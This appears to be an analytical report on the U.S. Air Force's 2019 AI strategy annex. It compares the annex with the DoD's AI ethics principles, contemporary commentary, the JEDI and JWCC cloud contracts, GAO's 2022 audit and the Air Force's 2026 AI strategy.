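The fifth focus area has one objective, in which the Air Force promises to "engage in dialogue on the ethical, moral, and legal implications" of using AI in military operations, "in concert with the Joint AI Center". The cross-functional team and the Air Force Research Laboratory are responsible for this objective.

The stated aim is to increase public trust. The U.S. Air Force wanted to "bridge any divide with non-traditional partners", which presumably means technology companies and researchers with little experience of defence work. It promised to stay "engaged, informed, and accountable" through links with universities and other groups. It also planned to share AI with allies and buy it faster, so the focus area concerns access to technology as much as ethics.

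Almost any discussion would meet the objective. Kanaan's public talks arguably did, since he often raised ethics and bias. The annex does not require the Air Force to publish what it learns, reach a decision or change a system in response. The Chief Digital and AI Office absorbed the JAIC, the Air Force's partner in the dialogue, in 2022.

In the annex, Goldfein and Donovan wrote that the Air Force must consider AI "in accordance with our ethical, moral, and legal obligations to the Nation". They also called everything the service does "a human endeavor" and promised to remain accountable to the public. These statements refer to existing duties and do not specify what an engineer, a commander or a pilot must do differently when a system uses AI.

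The annex contains no rules on testing an AI system before use, on which decisions a person must make, or on autonomous weapons. It mentions weapons that use AI only as something rivals are building. It uses the word "safety" twice, once for the supply chain and once in the title of a DoD focus area. The provenance requirement, listed under software, is the closest it comes to a safeguard that engineers could build into a system.

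The law of war and a 2012 DoD directive on autonomy in weapons already applied to the Air Force. The annex does not mention the directive, so readers could not learn from the annex which limits were in force.

### The Pentagon's principles

Within weeks, in October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, recommended a more specific set of five principles for the whole DoD. The board had spent a year on them and held two public listening sessions, three meetings with experts and two practical exercises with DoD leaders and staff. The supporting document for the board's *AI Principles* cites the annex as a sign of the military's commitment to ethics and quotes its passage about ethical, moral and legal obligations.

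The board's recommendations go well beyond that passage, as a comparison with the closest text in the annex shows.

| Principle | What the board recommended | Closest text in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for AI systems and their outcomes | A promise to remain accountable to the public |
| Equitable | The DoD takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | A call for diverse, representative training data |
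| Traceable | Technical experts understand how systems work and can audit their methods, data and design | Provenance for the outputs of algorithms |
| Reliable | Each system has a defined use, and the DoD tests its safety and security for that use throughout its life | "Risk-appropriate speed and scale" |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic controls can shut them down | None |

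The DoD adopted principles under the same five names in February 2020. They improve on the annex mainly by covering testing, human responsibility and the ability to switch a system off. They are still general. They call for "appropriate" human judgement without specifying how much a given system needs, and the board accepted that some principles might override others in some situations. GAO reports that companies had many questions about how to apply them. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, then wrote worksheets to guide developers through the principles.

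There was a good case for leaving such principles to the DoD. Congress had required the official in charge of the department's AI work, the JAIC's director, to help develop ethical and legal policies for it. The services fight together and often buy from the same companies, so separate principles could have led to different standards for similar Air Force and Navy drones. The board's study was also well under way when the annex came out, so any Air Force rules might have needed rewriting within months.

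The case against relying on department-wide principles is that they are rarely specific enough to guide a particular service. GAO had found in earlier work on weapons cybersecurity that some acquisition officials carried out DoD policy only after their own service had issued instructions. The Air Force also had reason to act early, because it was already urging everyone in the service, through the annex, to try AI. It could have set temporary rules, such as barring any prototype from influencing a decision to use force until an independent team had tested it.

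The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because the DoD could set common principles while the Air Force worked out how to apply them to its own aircraft, sensors and command centres. The annex only assigned two offices to hold a conversation. It could also have assigned an office to work out how the Air Force would apply the principles, and set a date for that work, even before the principles were final.

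## How commentators and auditors judged it

Most press coverage of the annex in September and October 2019 restated its contents. Lindsey Sheppard, an associate fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published the fullest early assessment the day after the annex came out. Two and a half years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the annex in an audit of the Pentagon's AI plans and found gaps that the early reviewers had not mentioned.

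### A mostly favourable first review

In CSIS's *Fly-Fight-AI*, Sheppard welcomed the annex mainly as a guide for budget planners. Surveys of federal, defence and intelligence staff had found that the most common obstacles to AI were budgets, organisational culture and a shortage of technical talent. She wrote that the DoD spent little on AI education and had trouble committing money to data and new IT, and she thought the annex gave planners clear direction to fund all three.

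The annex does not rank its aims, so a planner who could afford a coding course or a new data store, but not both, could not use it to choose between them.

Sheppard also praised the Air Force for accepting open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Many people in the DoD had assumed that classified code from a single supplier was safer, although AI developers depend heavily on open code. The annex's phrase is "free and publicly available algorithms", which differs slightly because a company can give a program away without publishing its code.

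Her main criticism was that the focus areas contained no explicit commitment to an "IT refresh", or renewal of the service's computing infrastructure. She considered computing power and data equally necessary for AI. The criticism is only partly fair, since objective 1.1 commits the Air Force to renting computing power from cloud companies. But airmen would still have to reach that cloud through old networks and office computers, and the annex does not make any office responsible for replacing them.

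Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted her criticism but read the annex more generously, as recognition that the service had to modernise its everyday technology. It also pointed to the "Digital Air Force" plan for IT architecture, data management and business reform, set out in a white paper of 9 July 2019. The Air Force therefore had plans to renew its IT, but the annex didn't mention them.

Sheppard found the services' commitment to AI uneven. The Army had set up an AI task force with a site at Carnegie Mellon University and told it to write an Army strategy. The Air Force had its AI Accelerator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Navy was reportedly investing more in robotics and autonomous vehicles but had published no direction on AI, and she thought this raised questions about its priorities.

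The Navy produced a classified annex in 2019, so its public silence did not prove that it had no plan. But Sheppard's doubts had some basis, because a Navy official later told GAO that some actions in the annex were proposals it never carried out.

Sheppard judged success by whether the Air Force would deliver AI that supported its missions. She doubted that any service could coordinate the necessary money, training and technology over several budget cycles without a written strategy.

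### What happened to the JEDI contract

Sheppard's concern about computing involved the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which the Air Force did not control. Under it, one company would have supplied cloud computing to the whole DoD for as much as $10 billion. When she wrote, the department had not yet chosen a company, and the contract faced questions about conflicts of interest. She warned that the delay might encourage each service to build its own system.

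Microsoft won the JEDI contract in October 2019, but its rivals fought the decision, as Jake Harrington explained in CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*. Amazon questioned Microsoft's technical ability and claimed that the Trump administration had improperly influenced the award. Oracle claimed that Amazon had improperly influenced the contract's requirements. In April 2021, a court ruling allowed further examination of the claim about the Trump administration.

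The DoD cancelled JEDI on 6 July 2021. Harrington attributed the decision to the prospect of further delay, but the department said in its announcement, *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract*, that its needs had changed and JEDI no longer met them. Both explanations could be true, since the department's needs had time to change during the long dispute.

Meanwhile, the Air Force was running Cloud ONE, a programme that used several commercial clouds. Sheppard had warned about this kind of separate system, but in 2020 the JAIC began using Cloud ONE as a substitute for JEDI.

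In December 2022 the DoD awarded JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Copp and O'Brien (2022) put its value at $9 billion in *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*. The department's chief information officer, John Sherman, said that none of its existing clouds could handle unclassified, secret and top-secret work across the whole organisation (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*).

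The Air Force seems to have been slow to use the new contract. When orders had passed $3.9 billion, an official at the agency that runs the contract said use was increasing "as the Air Force onboards to the contract now", according to MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*. The official did not break down the orders by service.

### What the press added

Like most of the coverage, FedScoop's *Air Force issues strategy for artificial intelligence* consists mainly of quotations and a list of the five focus areas. Inside Defense emphasised budget planning, and other outlets added some context.

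Federal News Network's *Air Force plans to stay ahead of HAL 9000* treated the annex as a plan for carrying out one item in the Air Force's wider digital strategy. It also raised the possibility that AI might breach citizens' privacy or make decisions that many people want to leave to humans, two dangers the annex does not discuss. It noted that Congress had already let the military services recruit skilled people directly as officers and promote them more flexibly.

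BigDATAwire's *Air Force AI Plan Treats Data as ‘Strategic’* (2019) set the annex in the context of US competition with China. It also said that the military needed technology companies' help to keep pace with China, but that its reliance on them had provoked opposition at firms such as Google. This was useful background, but the article attributed more to the annex than it contains. The annex does not name China, mention the industry's opposition or promise algorithms for future sensors.

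Neither Sheppard nor the reporters at these outlets remarked that the annex had no deadlines or costs.

### GAO's ten criteria

GAO published its audit on 30 March 2022, after the House Armed Services Committee asked it to assess the DoD's work on AI. It examined whether the 2018 DoD AI Strategy and nine related documents contained what a comprehensive strategy needs. Four of the nine covered the whole department, and five, including the annex, came from the services.

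Seven of its criteria came from its earlier work on strategic plans. The other three, on ethics, workforce and risk, came from federal standards for internal control, the rules agencies use to check their own management. Two analysts rated each document, and a third reviewed the results without knowing who the first two were. They then discussed any differences until they agreed. The table gives the totals for the nine related documents.

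| Criterion | What GAO looked for | Fully included | Partially included | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | The strategy's main purpose | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Problem, scope and method | The issues, the range covered and how the strategy was developed | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Goals | The overall results wanted | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Activities, milestones and measures | Steps towards the goals and ways to gauge progress | 1 | 8 | 0 |
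| Resources | Costs, and the people, technology and other resources needed | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Roles and coordination | Who manages and oversees the work, and how they coordinate | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| External factors | Outside conditions that could affect the goals | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Ethics | A commitment to integrity and ethical values | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Workforce | A commitment to recruit, develop and keep competent people | 8 | 1 | 0 |
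| Risk | Ways to identify, analyse and respond to risks | 0 | 4 | 5 |

These group totals partly reveal the annex's own ratings. All nine documents fully included goals, so the annex did too. None fully covered resources, external factors or risk, so the annex received at most a partial rating on each. It must have received at least a partial rating on milestones and on workforce. The ratings measure whether a document covers a subject, not how good its plans are.

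An Air Force official told GAO that the annex had no section on methodology because it followed the structure of the DoD strategy, which had none either. GAO rated the DoD strategy separately and found that it fully met four criteria and partially met six.

The official also said that the Air Force could not identify key external factors in 2019 because its AI work was too new. This explanation is less convincing, because a service can see that it must compete with companies for programmers, or that a cloud contract might be delayed, before it has working AI systems. The annex names some outside conditions, such as the speed of commercial development. GAO had given the DoD strategy partial credit for discussing adversaries' progress, which the annex also does.

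An Army official gave a better defence of short strategies, explaining that the Army usually puts performance measures in a later order for carrying out the plan. GAO also put much of the responsibility on the DoD, which had told the services to discuss the objectives of its strategy but not to cover matters such as performance measures, resources or risk.

The costs were also missing because AI is often one part of a larger system, and the defence budget does not list it separately. In April 2021 the JAIC counted 685 projects and budget accounts that included AI, but it left out classified work and could not calculate the total cost.

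GAO made seven recommendations, all to the DoD, which accepted them. GAO now lists six as implemented. The DoD satisfied the recommendation on the contents of future strategies by issuing a new department-wide AI strategy in November 2023 and guidance on carrying it out. It introduced an annual review in 2024 to satisfy the recommendation on regular reviews of the DoD strategy and the services' annexes. In its explanation, GAO mentions a review of the 2023 strategy but not of the 2019 annexes.

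The seventh recommendation, to define each service's role in joint AI work, remains open. The DoD had planned a directive on this but had not published it by August 2025, when it reorganised the office responsible. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

### The annex read against the same criteria

The annex does only partly well against the ten criteria, although GAO's analysts may have judged some points differently. Its purpose and goals are clear, and every line of effort has at least one responsible office. But the annex does not require those offices to report progress to anyone, which weakens Sheppard's claim that it created "a mechanism for accountability".

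The annex's objectives describe activities, such as setting data standards, but none has a date. The only performance measure is in the closing lines, where the U.S. Air Force promises to judge itself by its "demonstrated use of technology in the digital age". The annex gives no unit, starting point or target for this measure, so a base could claim to have met it by buying one chatbot or by halving its aircraft repair times.

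The annex covers the workforce well and ethics in less depth. It lists resources the Air Force needs, including cloud services and skilled people, but gives no quantities or costs.

The annex treats risk unevenly. It proposes more attractive careers to address the challenge of digital skills and culture, but offers no method for countering deception by adversaries. Near the end, it warns that AI will bring unexpected and significant costs, especially for those who fall behind. That is a reason to move quickly, but it does not help an official decide whether a particular system is ready.

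The unpublished appendix may fill some of these gaps.

### The 2026 strategy

During the audit, an Air Force official told GAO that the annex needed revision to include the Space Force, which did not exist when the annex came out. The Air Force had begun drafting an AI strategy for its whole department. The Space Force had no AI strategy then and had not decided whether to write one. It later issued a data and AI action plan for fiscal year 2024. The department-wide strategy came out in April 2026, four years after the audit.

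The new strategy is more ambitious. In 2019 the Air Force encouraged everyone to explore and build prototypes. In 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, wrote that the department would move from "deliberate experimentation" to using AI across the organisation. Under the new strategy, AI should help with combat decisions, maintenance and supply, office work, training, and the development of new equipment. One stated aim is to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. In the annex, the Air Force listed its five core missions, such as global strike, and expected AI to support all of them, but it did not describe particular uses in each.

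It also partly addresses Sheppard's complaint about infrastructure. The Department of the Air Force plans to build on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability and run AI on aircraft and at forward bases, where connections may be slow or fail. A spokesperson described further measures, including an isolated test area for commercial products, in GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*. The published strategy does not mention the test area, so it may be part of plans the department has not yet released.

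The sharpest change is in how the department chooses AI suppliers. In 2019 the Air Force hoped to win over reluctant partners through openness and discussion. The department will now give priority to companies whose AI models it can use for "any lawful purpose", so that American law rather than company policy sets the limits.

This preference is defensible because a commander needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency, and elected governments have a stronger claim than companies to decide how the military acts. But a company may know about weaknesses in its model that the law does not yet address, and a restriction on use can be a safety warning as well as a moral objection. The preference could also conflict with the department's plan to work with the leading AI laboratories. The strategy does not settle whether quality or freedom of use should count for more when the company with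 the best model restricts its use.

The department replaced the annex's language about ethical and moral obligations with language about law. The strategy does not discuss ethics or mention the DoD's ethical principles. Its examples of legal duties cover IT spending, privacy, information security, accessibility and record-keeping, but not the law of war. These are only examples, however, and the law of war still applies.

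The 2026 strategy is more specific about testing than the annex. Testers must keep assessing an AI system's abilities, safety and resistance to cyberattack, in proportion to the risk of its mission. But they should gather enough evidence for a quick decision and avoid an "exhaustive checklist". The department also told its Data and AI Board to shift from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal". Officials can take obstacles to a higher Pentagon board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy does not explain whether that board can waive safeguards based on the DoD's ethical principles, which are policy, not statute.

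Judged by GAO's criteria, the new strategy improves most in assigning roles. It gives specific duties to the chief data and AI officer, the acquisition offices, the head of cybersecurity and the people who run each mission. It still has no costs, dates or numerical targets, and no account of how the department developed it. It mentions "operational metrics" without naming any. It addresses risk with supplier checks and backup systems, but it also tells the main oversight board to concentrate on speed. These gaps are notable because the 2023 DoD strategy, which the Air Force cites, had led GAO to close its recommendation on the contents of future strategies.

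A forthcoming implementation plan may supply some of the missing details. The department describes the strategy as the "what" and "why" of AI adoption and promises to explain in the plan how it will deliver the necessary data, technology and workforce. It plans to assign decision-making authority in separate guidance. The Air Force took a similar approach with the annex, publishing its aims there and leaving the practical details to an appendix.

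The 2026 strategy does not mention the annex, so it does not formally replace it. A new DoD strategy had already superseded the 2018 strategy, which the annex supplemented, in November 2023. By March 2026 the Department of the Air Force had left the annex off its chief information officer's public list of AI strategies and related documents. The list did include an "AI Strategy" that only holders of a military access card could open. This may have been an earlier version of the strategy published in April.
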